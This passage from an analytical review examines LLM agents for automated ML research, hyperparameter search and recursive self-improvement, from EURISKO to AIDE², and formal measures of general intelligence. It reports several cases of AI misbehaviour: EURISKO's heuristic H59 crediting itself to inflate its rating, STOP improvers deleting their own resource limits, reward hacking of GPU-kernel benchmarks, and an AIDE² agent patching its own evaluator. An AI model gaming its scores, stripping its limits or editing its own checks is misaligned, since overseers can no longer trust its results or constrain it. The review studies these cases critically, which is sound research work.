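The experiment also handicapped the language models. The researchers turned off Qwen's step-by-step reasoning, and no model could use tools. The code-editing "agent" received the script and past results in a prompt and returned a complete new script, so it could not read a training log or try out an idea first. Opus and Gemini 3.1 Pro were tested only at editing code or within Centaur, so the poor result for the confined agent was obtained only with smaller models.

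### Later comparisons

Newer models have superseded Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Later studies compared some of these successors with conventional optimisers on other tasks, and the number of trials each method had explains the apparent conflict between their results.

*AgentHPOBench* (Huai, Fan et al., 2026) found a large advantage for agents. The benchmark uses 30 machine-learning projects from GitHub and allows five trials on each after a baseline run. A score of 0 matches the baseline, and 1 matches the result reported by the project's creators. Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.407 and GPT-5.5 averaged 0.305. The best conventional method scored 0.018, and TPE scored −0.113, which is worse than keeping the baseline settings.

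However, five trials are too few for TPE to become effective. Rodrigues, Vas and colleagues (2026), in *When Is an LLM Worth It for Hyperparameter Optimization?*, note that the widely used Optuna version picks its first ten trials at random. If Huai and colleagues kept that default, their TPE was random search. They also scored the fifth trial instead of the best of the five. In practice, anyone using random search would keep the best result, or the baseline if no trial beat it, so their score could not fall below zero.

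The benchmark shows that a good model can pick decent settings almost immediately and can also learn from results. One open model's score fell from 0.148 to 0.052 when it could not see the outcomes of earlier trials.

Even an agent's fast start may owe little to the language model. Rodrigues and colleagues had Claude Haiku tune classifiers on eight tables of data. As in earlier systems, the loop began with a default configuration chosen by people. That configuration reached 88.7% accuracy before the model had proposed anything, while random search averaged 83.7% on its first draw. Over the next eleven trials, Haiku's proposals added 0.4 percentage points in cross-validation and nothing on held-out tests. When random search started from the same default, it caught up by the fifth trial and was ahead by the twelfth. Ferreira and colleagues avoided this unequal start by running every method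 from Karpathy's settings.

In *Agentic Bayesian Optimization through Surrogate-Augmented Autoresearch* (2026), Brunzema, Tiao and colleagues separate knowledge from search more directly by testing Claude Opus 4.8 on mathematical functions with disguised names and on simulated chemical reactions described in plain language. On the disguised functions, LLAMBO and Centaur did much worse than a standard Bayesian optimiser and sometimes worse than random sampling. On the reactions, LLAMBO started well but stalled. For one reaction, it finished 38.6 points short of the best possible yield, while the standard optimiser finished 1.3 points short and an Opus agent that could call a Bayesian optimiser as a tool finished 0.5 points short.

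Centaur's poor results suggest that its success on autoresearch may not carry over to other problems. But the evidence is mixed. *Prior Knowledge or Search?* (2026) reports that Centaur and CMA-ES both beat three language models on a set of five-dimensional test functions. The studies do agree that a language model without useful prior knowledge is a poor numerical optimiser.

### Good guesses and poor judgement

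If an agent's main strength is knowing what usually works, it shouldn't matter much how the loop decides which changes to keep. Yitao Li (2026), in *Greedy Is a Strong Default*, tested this with Claude Opus 4.6. The simplest rule, greedy hill climbing, keeps a change only if the score improves, as autoresearch does. Its weakness is that it can get stuck at a point where every small change makes things worse, even though a much better solution exists further away. Simulated annealing avoids this by sometimes accepting a change that lowers the score, with probability

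exp(−loss in score ÷ *T*),

where the "temperature" *T* falls over time, so that the search explores early and settles down later.

When a language model proposed the changes, annealing did not help. On a task of writing rules to diagnose breast cancer, greedy search averaged 95.9% accuracy after about three rounds, and annealing averaged 94.1% after about seven. Running several agents in parallel did not help either. The first round usually produced most of the gain, and in an image-classification task, two of three independent runs ended with the same values for all 16 settings. Li's explanation is that the model proposes only conventional configurations, and that this small region of the search space usually has a single peak, which greedy search can climb.

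The agents also needed fewer trials. When tuning a small language model to classify film reviews, they reached 92.4% accuracy after about nine training runs, while TPE reached 92.2% after 20. The difference in accuracy amounts to about two reviews in a test set of 872. On the image task, the agents had no catastrophic failures, while 60% of random trials failed. These advantages matter when each trial takes a lot of compute. But they come mostly from recalling good practice, and an agent that makes most of its gain in the first round and then stops is doing little searching.

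Agents may also get worse at judging their ideas as a loop goes on. In *Rehearse*, Ji and Ding (2026) asked language models to pick the better of two proposed code changes without seeing the results. The pairs came from the public logs of an automated research system, and in most of them one change had improved the score and the other had not. Each model judged every pair twice, with the order reversed, and a verdict counted only if both answers agreed.

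Early in a loop, 82.8% of the models' verdicts were correct. After three or more successful changes had accumulated, only 56.9% were, which is not far above chance. Yet the share of pairs on which the models gave a consistent verdict rose from 76% to 85%. A Bayesian optimiser is meant to become more accurate as results accumulate, because each one gives its statistical model more data.

The judges in that test had no record of the loop's earlier attempts, whereas a real agent usually has one. When the judges were given the full history, their late-stage accuracy was 70.8%, but it recovered to 83.5% when they were given only the few past attempts most similar to each proposal. So the problem seems to be largely how agents use their records, and better software can help. Ji and Ding added such a memory to the autoresearch loop and had the agent compare several ideas before running one. With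 both changes, the average improvement after 100 experiments rose from 7.1% to 10.7%.

### Did 10,000 experiments produce an invention?

The strongest claim that agents do more than tune comes from Xiaoyi Li (2026), in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning*. Two agents, running on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, worked for 27 days on software that detects collisions in dashcam videos, and completed 10,469 experiments. For each one they chose a pretrained vision model, an encoder that tracks changes over time, and various training settings. The options came from a preset menu with

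6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 4 × 3 × 5 × 5 = 108,000

combinations, plus some settings that could take any value in a range. The first three factors describe the architecture: six vision models, five encoders and four ways of pooling the results.

Li then grouped the runs by vision model and encoder, and measured how much of the variation in performance lay between the groups:

*η*² = variation between group averages ÷ total variation.

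Differences between architectures accounted for 94% of the variation, and differences within an architecture accounted for the other 6%. Li concludes that the agents performed "genuine architecture search" and did not just adjust hyperparameters.

The 94% figure is based on 838 runs with usable records, all made after the last software bug was fixed. It depends heavily on how many runs each group contained, and fell to 50% when Li took ten runs from each group. More importantly, it reflects the options on offer rather than the agents. If one available vision model is much better than another, architecture will explain most of the variation no matter who chooses. In Li's second dataset, architecture still explained 75% of the variation, even though the 31 configurations were random draws with no agent involved.

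A better test is whether the agents found good configurations faster than chance. After 50 experiments, their best score was 0.985, compared with 0.965 for configurations drawn at random from the same options. (Both scores exceed the 0.9245 that Li gives for the best configuration overall, so they must come from a different measurement.) But Li started counting the agents' 50 experiments only after the last bug fix. By then the agents had already run more than 7,000 others and moved towards the best vision model, while random search started with no earlier results.

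The winning combination, a vision model called V-JEPA 2 with an encoder called Zipformer, came from a menu of 108,000 combinations, and people had put both parts on it. Li emphasises that no human had proposed this combination, but that is true of almost any on the menu. The agents went beyond the menu with one idea, joining the outputs of three vision models, and the best version ranked tenth. Combining models is a standard technique, so this is weak evidence of invention, but an optimiser confined to the menu could not have produced it.

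The bugs also show that agents choosing from a menu can miss faults in the software behind it. For much of the project, the software silently ignored the agents' choice of loss function, yet they kept adjusting it. Because of another bug, the software tested models on contaminated data. People eventually found these faults, and as they fixed the four main bugs, the best score rose from 0.8478 to 0.9245.

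### Is editing code still search?

Defenders of autoresearch argue that it differs in kind from conventional search because an agent that edits code can change things a person left out of a fixed search space, such as the order of the training data or the formula for the loss. Ferreira and colleagues' results give this some support. The same Qwen model scored 0.9904 (lower is better) when it could change only 14 settings and 0.9814 when it could rewrite the script. The model with 0.8 billion parameters gained nothing from the same freedom, so the benefit depends on the model being capable enough.

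The reply is that code editing is still search, except that the candidates are programs instead of lists of numbers. AutoML-Zero and the search that found the Lion optimizer had already explored spaces of programs. And because people decided in advance how to score results, autoresearch remains a narrow search however freely the agent edits the code.

I find the reply correct about the logic, but it leaves out why language models matter here. 

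A random edit to a training script almost always breaks it, so earlier program searches used small, specially designed languages and huge numbers of trials. Bayesian optimisers are also hard to apply to code because they need some measure of how similar two candidates are, and Brunzema and colleagues acknowledge that their system does not yet handle code changes. A language model can propose edits that run and have a reasonable chance of helping, which makes it practical to search a range of code changes that conventional methods can barely explore.

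An agent's freedom to decide how to search may matter as much as the size of the space it searches. *How Good Are Coding Agents at Automatic Algorithm Design?* (2026) compared general coding agents with systems in which a language model proposes code but a fixed program runs the search. On a route-planning problem, the agents beat one such system, OpenEvolve, even though OpenEvolve could also change the whole program.

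Agents often use an open search space to adjust more numbers. *AutoScientists* (2026) describes a team of agents that lowered the autoresearch score from 0.9948 to 0.9777. More than half of that gain came from halving the batch size, which the first agent had also discovered. The agents also removed a layer and cut the number of steps in a calculation inside the weight-update rule from five to four. The number of steps is not among Ferreira's 14 hyperparameters, so the open space did help, but only by giving the agents more numbers to adjust.

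Chi and colleagues measured this habit with newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6. They gave agents four hours to improve the training algorithm in each of ten research projects, then retrained from scratch with the agents' code. Of the 263 submissions whose changes could be classified, 141 changed only settings of the training run, such as its length or learning rate. The other 122 changed how the model learned, for example through its loss function or training data. These 122 averaged 0.226 and the first group averaged 0.126, on a scale where the original algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. Stronger agents made the second kind of change more often, so the changes themselves may not explain the whole gap.

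Some of these submissions went well beyond tuning. In one project, the original algorithm trained a model to solve puzzles by trial and error, and the model solved 17% of them. Several agents wrote code to generate puzzles with their optimal moves and trained the model to imitate the moves, which raised its score to 100%. Imitation learning is an old technique, but a search over the original algorithm's hyperparameters would not have found it.

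An open search space can also let progress last longer. Once an optimiser has found the best values for 14 settings, further search is useless, but an agent searching over programs can always try another one. Even so, the agent may run out of good proposals long before it has tried all the good programs. In the logs that Ji and Ding studied, 70% of changes helped in the first two rounds and 43% from the sixth round on, while the average gain from a helpful change fell from 3.6% to 0.3%.

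## What happens when an agent rewrites its own workflow?

An agent that rewrites its own workflow might get better at proposing changes, unlike an agent that only tunes a training script. Researchers have attempted versions of this since the 1970s. The most thorough attempt so far is AIDE², which Weco AI published in September 2026. In some of these systems, however, the agent making the changes improves a different agent instead of itself.

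### EURISKO

Douglas Lenat conceived EURISKO in 1976 because his earlier program, AM, had got stuck. AM looked for mathematical concepts by altering short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp. It relied on 243 heuristics, or rules of thumb, and could not invent new ones. As Lenat explained in *EURISKO* (1983), the new program stored heuristics in the same format as any other concept, so they could alter one another. For example, one heuristic recommended generalising anything that had often worked. EURISKO applied it to another heuristic, H12, and made a looser copy by changing an "and" in its conditions to an "or". The copy seemed relevant more often than H12 but was useful no more often. EURISKO deleted the copy, wrote several rules against that kind of edit, and kept two of them.

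At first, such edits almost always produced nonsense, because they blindly changed long stretches of Lisp, sometimes more than a page. The edits worked much better after Lenat divided the heuristics into small labelled parts, which cut the average piece of code from 60 lines to 3. Lenat and Brown argued in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* that the way a program represents its ideas had mattered for AM too. *Beyond Fixed Representations* (2026) attributes much of AM's apparent creativity to an encoding in which random changes to programs happened to produce meaningful mathematics.

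Lenat's EURISKO could change almost all of itself, including its main control loop, although Lenat wrote that editing the loop "always resulted in bugs". One of its heuristics, H59, reached almost the highest possible rating by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever EURISKO made a valuable conjecture. This is an early case of reward hacking, which means raising the measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. Lenat then had to put a small amount of code out of the heuristics' reach, because they could have edited an ordinary safeguard too.

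The best-known test was a tournament of Traveller, a war game in which players design a fleet of spaceships within a budget. EURISKO's fleet had 96 ships, most of them small, while rivals typically brought about 20 huge ones. The fleet won in 1981, and a redesigned one won under new rules in 1982. Lenat removed bad heuristics and rewarded good ones every morning, and he gave himself about 60% of the credit.

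The victories show that the fleets were good, but not that EURISKO had become better at finding heuristics. Lenat came closest to testing that with an informal comparison in a simulation of animal evolution. The animals barely improved under random mutation but improved quickly once heuristics guided the mutations. For decades nobody else could check, because Lenat kept the code to himself. The code later turned up in public archives, as White_Flame recounts in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*.

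### Language models as editors

Language models break the code they edit far less often than EURISKO did. Zelikman, Lorch and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP)*, used one to build a program that improves itself. They began with a short "improver" that takes a piece of code and a way of scoring it, asks GPT-4 for several better versions, and returns the one with the highest score. The improver is also a piece of code, so they had it improve itself:

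*I*ₜ = *I*ₜ₋₁(*û*, *I*ₜ₋₁, *L*).

Here *L* is the language model, whose weights never change, and *û* is the score of an improver. To compute it, the program lets the improver work on a set of practice tasks and averages the results:

*û*(*I*) = average of *u*(*I*(*u*, *s*, *L*)) over the tasks,

where *s* is the starting solution to a task and *u* is that task's own score.

The main task was a puzzle about strings of ten bits. Each string's label shows whether the number of ones in certain hidden positions is odd or even, but some labels are wrong, and the solver has to predict the correct labels of new strings. The average result on fresh puzzles rose over the first few rounds of self-improvement with GPT-4, but fell with two weaker models, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral. Zelikman and colleagues then tested one of the better improvers on five new tasks, and it beat the original on all five. Its score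 rose from 21% to 75% on a logic problem called 3-SAT, but only from 20.6% to 22.1% on a problem about assigning facilities to locations.

STOP comes close to recursion because the part that changes also makes the next change. But the score measures how well an improver solves puzzles, and Zelikman and colleagues acknowledge that a better puzzle solver need not be better at improving itself. They say STOP is not full recursive self-improvement, because the language model stays the same. They also ran into a version of Lenat's problem. When they put resource limits in the improver's own prompt, later improvers deleted the limits, so the researchers moved them into the description of the score.

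Hu, Lu and Clune (2024), in *Automated Design of Agentic Systems*, kept the agent that designs workflows separate from the workflows themselves. A "meta agent" running on GPT-4 wrote Python workflows for the weaker GPT-3.5. A program tested each workflow on sample questions and added it to an archive, which the meta agent read before its next attempt. The workflows could contain anything Python can express, while the meta agent and the tests stayed the same. On a set of grid puzzles, the best workflow combined three ideas that first appeared separately, in rounds 5, 11 and 12. The discovered workflows beat hand-designed ones by 14.4 percentage points on school mathematics and by 13.6 points out of 100 on reading comprehension. But none of them replaced the meta agent, so its later proposals benefited only from a longer archive, much as in autoresearch.

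In the *Darwin Godel Machine* (2025), the rewritten agents make the later rewrites. The system starts with one coding agent that has a command line and a file-editing tool. The agent reads logs of its own failures, proposes a change and edits its own code to produce a "child". If the child can still edit code, it joins an archive, from which the system picks parents for later rounds. The agents can change their tools, prompts and working methods, but the model's weights, the tests and the rules for maintaining the archive and choosing parents stay the same.

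In published results collected by Li and colleagues, the best agent after 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 50% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from GitHub, compared with 20% for the first agent. On Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several programming languages, the score rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. The model dates from 2024, and newer ones do far better. The changes were practical, such as reading a few lines instead of a whole file, replacing one string instead of rewriting everything, and writing several solutions and choosing the best. The details of a change mattered a lot, as two agents that both tried to edit files more precisely scored 23.3% and 40.5%.

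For now, the control experiments are more informative than the scores. In one, the agents that made the changes were kept from improving, and the best result on SWE-bench was 39%, compared with 50% for the full system. Only 32.5% of the agents produced could still edit code, compared with 51.3% in the full system. This suggests that the improved agents were better at changing agents, if only because they broke them less often. However, fixing software and rewriting a coding agent require much the same skill, so the result may not hold for agents that improve at something else.

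The archive mattered even more. The best agent reached only 23% without it, and 39.7% when the system always favoured the best-scoring parents. Greedy selection was good enough on the small tuning tasks that Yitao Li studied, but here it discarded agents whose descendants would have done well. So the largest contribution came from a search method that people wrote and the agents could not edit. Two other systems, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, do let agents edit the procedure for making changes, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026).

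### How AIDE² works

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine wrote software. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried to make an agent better at AI research and engineering. Their system, AIDE², has one loop inside another.

The inner loop resembles autoresearch. A research agent *a* receives working code for a task and edits it repeatedly to raise a score. It bases each attempt on the earlier ones:

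next attempt = *a*(earlier attempts, their public scores).

The agent stops once it has spent a fixed number of dollars on using the language model and running its solutions. It then submits one solution, which a program scores on data the agent has never seen. The agent's grade is its average private score over all *T* tasks:

*g*(*a*) = (private score on task 1 + … + private score on task *T*) ÷ *T*.

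In each task, an agent trains a machine-learning model, writes an algorithm for a problem like those in programming contests, or improves the workflow of another agent. Each agent attempts each task several times to reduce the effect of luck.

In the outer loop, the research agent's own code is what changes. A second agent, *A*, reads the previous research agents and their grades and writes a new one:

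*a*ₖ = *A*(earlier agents, their grades).

The new agent replaces the current one only if its grade *g* is higher. *A* cannot change this rule, but it can rewrite how a research agent chooses between its own solutions, because that is part of the research agent's code.

The fixed budget prevents an agent from getting a better grade by spending more money. The split between public and private scores guards against research agents that overfit, meaning they find solutions that suit the public data but fail elsewhere. The split mattered in about a quarter of the cases where the system graded a new agent and rejected it, because the new agent had beaten the current one on the public scores. But *A* sees the private grades, and the system uses them to choose between dozens of agents, so even those grades may be too high.

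The first research agent, AIDE₀, was a pared-down version of AIDE, an agent that Weco built for machine-learning tasks. For *A*, Srikanth and colleagues used AIDE-human, the paper's name for the production agent that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. It ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The research agents ran on Gemini 3 Flash, a cheaper Google model that did at least as well as more expensive ones on these tasks at these budgets.

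### Seven changes in eight days

The main run lasted eight days. AIDE-human proposed 99 new agents, and seven of them in turn became the current agent. The current agent's grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778, above AIDE-human's 0.749 on the same tasks. Two further runs also made progress, with two and four accepted changes.

The seven accepted changes came at proposals 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, so they did not come faster as the run went on. There was no reason to expect them to, since AIDE-human wrote every proposal and stayed the same throughout. The average accepted change raised the grade by about 0.011. Srikanth and colleagues describe differences of 0.004 to 0.007 as small compared with the variation between runs, so luck may have contributed to a few of the accepted changes. A lucky grade can do lasting harm because every later agent has to beat it.

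The final agent, AIDE₈₅, differs from AIDE₀ mainly in how it searches and what it remembers. AIDE₀ always tried to improve its best solution, so nearly all its attempts descended from a single draft. AIDE₈₅ has five strategies for writing solutions, such as "conservative" and "aggressive rewrite". It usually chooses between them with UCB1, a standard method for balancing strategies that have worked against ones it has hardly tried. In its usual form, UCB1 picks the strategy with the highest value of

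average score + √(2 ln *N* ÷ *n*),

where *N* is the number of attempts so far and *n* is the number that used this strategy. Suppose that after 40 attempts, one strategy has averaged 0.70 over 25 attempts and another has averaged 0.60 over 5. Their values are about 1.24 and 1.81, so the second gets the next attempt. Every five steps, AIDE₈₅ also takes its best solution so far and continues it under a different strategy, in case the current approach has stopped working.

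AIDE₀ puts the complete history of its attempts into every request to the language model. AIDE₈₅ uses a short summary instead, and adds recent error messages only if at least 15% of its attempts have had bugs. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically 7 to 50 times shorter than AIDE₀'s, depending on the benchmark. Under a fixed budget, the agent can spend the savings on more attempts.

These are sensible engineering improvements, and most of the ideas are familiar. The rejected proposals are also mostly standard search techniques, such as populations that evolve separately and exchange members, tournaments, restarts, and majority votes. Srikanth and colleagues found no close precedent for one rejected idea, which was to suspect overfitting when the search kept returning to the same solution. Its grade was only 0.004 below the current agent's.

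The workflow also accumulated parts that do nothing. One rule was meant to stop the agent from picking a solution with an abnormally high score, but when the researchers replayed it on later runs, it never changed the agent's choice. They say they do not know which parts of AIDE₈₅ matter.

### Results outside the loop

Srikanth and colleagues next tested the agents on four benchmarks that were not used in the run. ALE-Bench contains programming-contest problems, MLE-Bench contains machine-learning competitions, and FML-Bench contains research code for problems such as privacy and robustness. In the fourth, based on WeatherBench 2, agents improve a physics-based weather forecasting model, a task unlike anything in the run. Higher scores are better on all four, and the table gives one standard error after each average.

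| Agent | ALE-Bench | MLE-Bench | WeatherBench 2 | FML-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE₀, the starting point | 1536 ± 33 | 0.678 ± 0.006 | 0.262 ± 0.205 | 15.0% ± 0.9 |
| AIDE₄₇, after five accepted changes | 1713 ± 26 | 0.730 ± 0.005 | 0.798 ± 0.003 | 19.7% ± 1.2 |
| AIDE₈₅, after seven | 1790 ± 9 | 0.722 ± 0.011 | 0.793 ± 0.005 | 19.9% ± 1.1 |
| AIDE-human | 1511 ± 35 | 0.708 ± 0.007 | 0.404 ± 0.193 | 19.6% ± 1.0 |

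The improvement over AIDE₀ is convincing, because it appears on all four benchmarks. It was not just a matter of affording more attempts, either. On FML-Bench every agent had at most 100 steps, and AIDE₈₅ still did much better than AIDE₀. (A few of AIDE₀'s runs there did end early because its prompts became too long for the language model.)

The comparison with AIDE-human is less one-sided. AIDE₈₅ is clearly better on ALE-Bench, but the two are effectively tied on MLE-Bench and FML-Bench. On the weather task, AIDE₈₅ found nearly the same good solution in all three runs, while AIDE-human found a comparable one at most once, which is promising but only one task. The loop's clearest win over two years of human engineering was on ALE-Bench, where AIDE-human had no measurable advantage over AIDE₀, the pared-down agent the loop started from. The last two accepted changes also clearly helped only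 on ALE-Bench.

Reward hacking also fell. In this test, agents had to speed up GPU kernels, small programs that carry out single operations on the chip. The agents saw how fast each kernel ran on its own, and the researchers then put it into a real training program. They counted a case as reward hacking if the kernel looked more than 2% faster on its own but crashed or lost more than half of its speed-up in training. AIDE₀ did this in 55% of 38 cases, AIDE₄₇ in 39% and AIDE₈₅ in 32%. AIDE-human's rate was 39%.

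Srikanth and colleagues emphasise that the loop never explicitly selected for less reward hacking. But it did select agents whose solutions worked on data the agents could not see, which is closely related. In every request for code, AIDE₈₅ also reminds the language model that a private test will follow. The definition of reward hacking covers any kernel that crashes in real use, so some of the fall may reflect more careful programming rather than less exploitation of the score. There were only 38 cases, so the gap between AIDE₈₅ and AIDE-human amounts to about three kernels.

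### The ignition test

AIDE-human proposed every change in the main run, so the run could not show whether the research agents had become better at improving agents. Srikanth and colleagues tested this separately with what they call an ignition test, which compares how well the new agents and the agent that discovered them run the outer loop. They argue that gains can accelerate only if the new agents run it better.

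AIDE₄₇ ran the outer loop for 50 steps in each of three runs, and AIDE-human did the same for comparison. In both cases, the research agent they were improving started as AIDE₄₇. The final grades averaged 0.780 with AIDE₄₇ in charge and 0.782 with AIDE-human. AIDE₄₇ got close to its final grade after about 20 steps, while AIDE-human took about 40.

Faster progress would be valuable if it were real, but Srikanth and colleagues rightly call the test inconclusive. Luck affects each research agent's work on its tasks and which changes the outer loop keeps and builds on. Three runs of each agent are too few to average this out. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and in two of those, every result in one group is better than every result in the other. So even if every run of AIDE₄₇ had beaten every run of AIDE-human, or the reverse, chance alone would produce such a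 split one time in ten, and the actual results overlapped. More runs would have been very expensive, as would testing the final agents on the outside benchmarks.

The similar final grades may also be weak evidence that the two agents are equally able. Most of the easy improvements to a workflow for Gemini 3 Flash may already have been made by the time its grade nears 0.78, in which case two agents of different ability could finish with similar grades. The main run, in which AIDE-human continued from AIDE₄₇, also finished at 0.778.

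The experiment had no third group with AIDE₀ in charge. AIDE-human is the right comparison for a company deciding which agent to use next, but testing whether the loop made AIDE₄₇ a better improver requires comparing it with AIDE₀, the agent it came from. AIDE₄₇ might be a much better improver than AIDE₀ and still only equal AIDE-human, and this experiment could not have detected that improvement.

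### Does the improved agent make the next change?

If the self is whatever will make the next round of changes, these systems differ in an important way.

| System | What makes the changes | What it changes | Does the new version make later changes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EURISKO | Its heuristics, with Lenat pruning them | Heuristics and other concepts | Yes |
| STOP | The current improver, using GPT-4 | The improver | Yes |
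| Automated Design of Agentic Systems | A meta agent on GPT-4 | Workflows for GPT-3.5 | No |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | An agent from the archive | A copy of its own code | Yes |
| AIDE², main run | AIDE-human on Claude Opus 4.7 | A research agent on Gemini 3 Flash | No |
| AIDE², ignition test | AIDE₄₇ | A copy of AIDE₄₇, then that copy's successors | AIDE₄₇ does, but its successors do not |

Srikanth and colleagues describe AIDE² as an agent that proposes changes to its own code. That description is misleading for the main run, because AIDE-human and AIDE₀ are different programs, though similar in design, and AIDE-human's code never changed. The main run was a narrow search whose target was an AI research agent. In defence of the description, the researchers could make the loop recursive by promoting each new agent to the outer loop. They have a sound reason for not doing so automatically,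 since an agent with a better grade might be worse at improving agents.

The word "self" is harder to defend when one model writes the workflow and another runs it. Claude Opus 4.7, the more capable model, wrote the workflow for the cheaper Gemini 3 Flash. Some of the gain may come from transferring Opus's knowledge of search algorithms to Gemini 3 Flash through code. That would be closer to teaching than to self-improvement, and it would not continue indefinitely, because Opus stays the same. The same objection applies to Automated Design of Agentic Systems, where GPT-4 wrote agents for GPT-3.5, but not to the Darwin Gödel Machine's SWE-bench experiment, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet both wrote the changes and solved the tasks.

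People also chose the tasks, the budget and the rule for keeping changes in AIDE², which makes it bounded refinement in Chen and colleagues' classification. H59 shows why researchers want a fixed evaluator, but the one in AIDE² was not completely fixed. The private scoring program for one task had a bug that made it crash and fail every test case if a solution failed just one. AIDE₈₅ includes a patch that prevents this. Srikanth and colleagues point out that the agent repaired the evaluation when it might have exploited it. But the patch may also have raised AIDE₈₅'s grade without making it better at research, and an agent that can repair its own test might also be able to weaken it. This makes the four outside benchmarks more trustworthy.

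Frozen weights limit how much a new workflow can improve an agent, but the improvement can still be large. With a larger budget on ALE-Bench, Gemini 3 Flash scored 1858 using AIDE₈₅'s workflow, while Claude Fable 5, a much stronger model, scored 1796 using AIDE₀'s. (Overlong prompts cut short 48 of AIDE₀'s runs in this experiment, which exaggerates the new workflow's benefit.) The new workflow also helped Fable 5 on ALE-Bench, but it made no measurable difference on MLE-Bench, perhaps because Fable 5 already did well enough there without it.

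## What separates a gain on one target from a gain in general capability?

AIDE²'s workflow improved results on four benchmarks that nobody had used to select it, so its gains look broader than a high score on the selection tasks alone would suggest. But how broad a gain is depends on which other tasks count and how much each one matters.

### Targets and spillover

Suppose someone tests an agent on many tasks and gives each task *i* a weight *w*ᵢ, with the weights adding up to 1. The agent's general performance is the weighted average of its scores *s*ᵢ:

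*G* = Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ.

If a loop tunes the agent on task *j* alone, its general performance changes by

Δ*G* = *w*ⱼΔ*s*ⱼ + Σ *w*ᵢΔ*s*ᵢ,

where the sum now covers every task except *j*. The first part is the gain on the target. The second is the spillover, or the effect on everything the loop did not tune. A gain in general capability needs positive spillover on many tasks.

If an agent scores 50 on each of 100 equally weighted tasks and tuning raises one score to 90, the average rises only to 50.4. If the same change also lowers the other 99 scores by half a point each, the average falls to 49.9. A 0.4-point rise in the average could come from a 40-point gain on one task or a 0.4-point gain on every task, so it helps to count how many tasks improved as well.

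### Two formal measures

Someone still has to choose the tasks and the weights. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, avoided choosing by including every environment that a computer could simulate. An environment here is anything that takes in an agent's actions and returns observations and rewards, with a total reward of at most 1. Their measure of an agent *π* is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*), summed over all environments *μ*.

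*V* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and *K* is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces the environment. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that takes ten more bits to describe counts about a thousandth as much. Legg and Hutter justify this weighting by Occam's razor. An agent never knows for certain what environment it is in, and they think an intelligent agent should favour the simplest explanation of what it has seen.

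"Universal Intelligence" uses IBM's chess computer Deep Blue to illustrate the difference between skill and generality. Deep Blue plays superb chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment, and Deep Blue fails in nearly all the others. The paper's measure of intelligence ranks it below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions have worked so far. An agent tuned to a single benchmark would also rank low on this measure, even if it did very well on that benchmark.

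No program can compute *K* exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it difficult to build a test based on the measure. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) endorses the wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for weighting them this way. The weights also don't match what people want from AI. Medical research takes place in a very complicated environment, so a large gain there could count for less than a small gain at guessing coin tosses.

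The AI researcher François Chollet rejects the idea of one absolute scale. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, argues that generality is always relative to a range of tasks that someone has chosen, and he suggests using tasks that matter to humans. He also thinks skill is the wrong thing to measure, because developers can "buy" it on any task with enough built-in knowledge or practice. He defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system turns knowledge and experience into skill at tasks it was not prepared for. Leaving out an average over possible courses of training, each task contributes

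value of the task × skill reached × generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience).

Priors are the share of a good solution that the system contains from the start, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the system can't get from its starting state and the simplest program that fits the training examples. Efficiency is this difficulty divided by the sum of priors and experience. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on a task with a difficulty of 0.6. The first starts with priors of 0.1 and needs 0.2 of experience, so its efficiency is 2. The second starts with priors of 0.5 and needs 0.7 of experience, so its efficiency is 0.5, a quarter of the first system's.

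Chollet's scheme treats a network together with its training algorithm as the intelligent system, and the trained network as its product, so autoresearch tunes an intelligent system under this definition. Karpathy's leaderboard entry reached the required standard with less training text per weight, which is a gain in efficiency. But the gain is on one task, and some of it may come from settings that suit that task, which Chollet would count as extra priors. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that ARC-AGI, the puzzle benchmark Chollet built on this definition, may also become narrow and end up measuring aptitude for one class of abstract puzzle.

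### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert helped to prove in the 1990s, show that all search methods perform equally well on average if every possible problem is equally likely. Without that assumption, the theorems don't imply that every gain on one task must come with a loss elsewhere.

For example, suppose a network can have 8, 9 or 10 layers, and each choice is either good or bad. That makes eight possible patterns. If all eight are equally likely, then 10 layers is as likely to be bad as good even after we learn that 8 is bad and 9 is good, so no method could beat guessing. Real networks are more predictable because similar settings usually give similar results, which is why hill climbing works.

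*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) stresses that the theorems do not recommend treating all problems as equally likely. A method's success depends on how well it fits the problems people actually give it. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases in Machine Learning* (Goldblum et al., 2023) argues that real problems share a lot of structure and that neural networks are well suited to it. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) adds that ignoring such structure would make general intelligence impossible, which contradicts experience. Wolpert argues, however, that the existence of structure in real problems doesn't by itself show which method fits them.

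The no-free-lunch theorems guarantee that a method that beats random search on some problems loses to it on others. But those losses could all fall on patternless problems that nobody will want to solve, so only experiments can show whether a tuned agent gets worse at useful tasks.

### One narrow score that produced broad ability

Language models complicate the contrast between narrow targets and general ability. Their basic training lowers a single number, the prediction loss, yet they learn to translate, write code and answer questions about law. The usual explanation is that text contains traces of nearly everything people do. A model can't reliably predict what follows "17 × 6 =" without some arithmetic, or the next line of a working program without some knowledge of programming.

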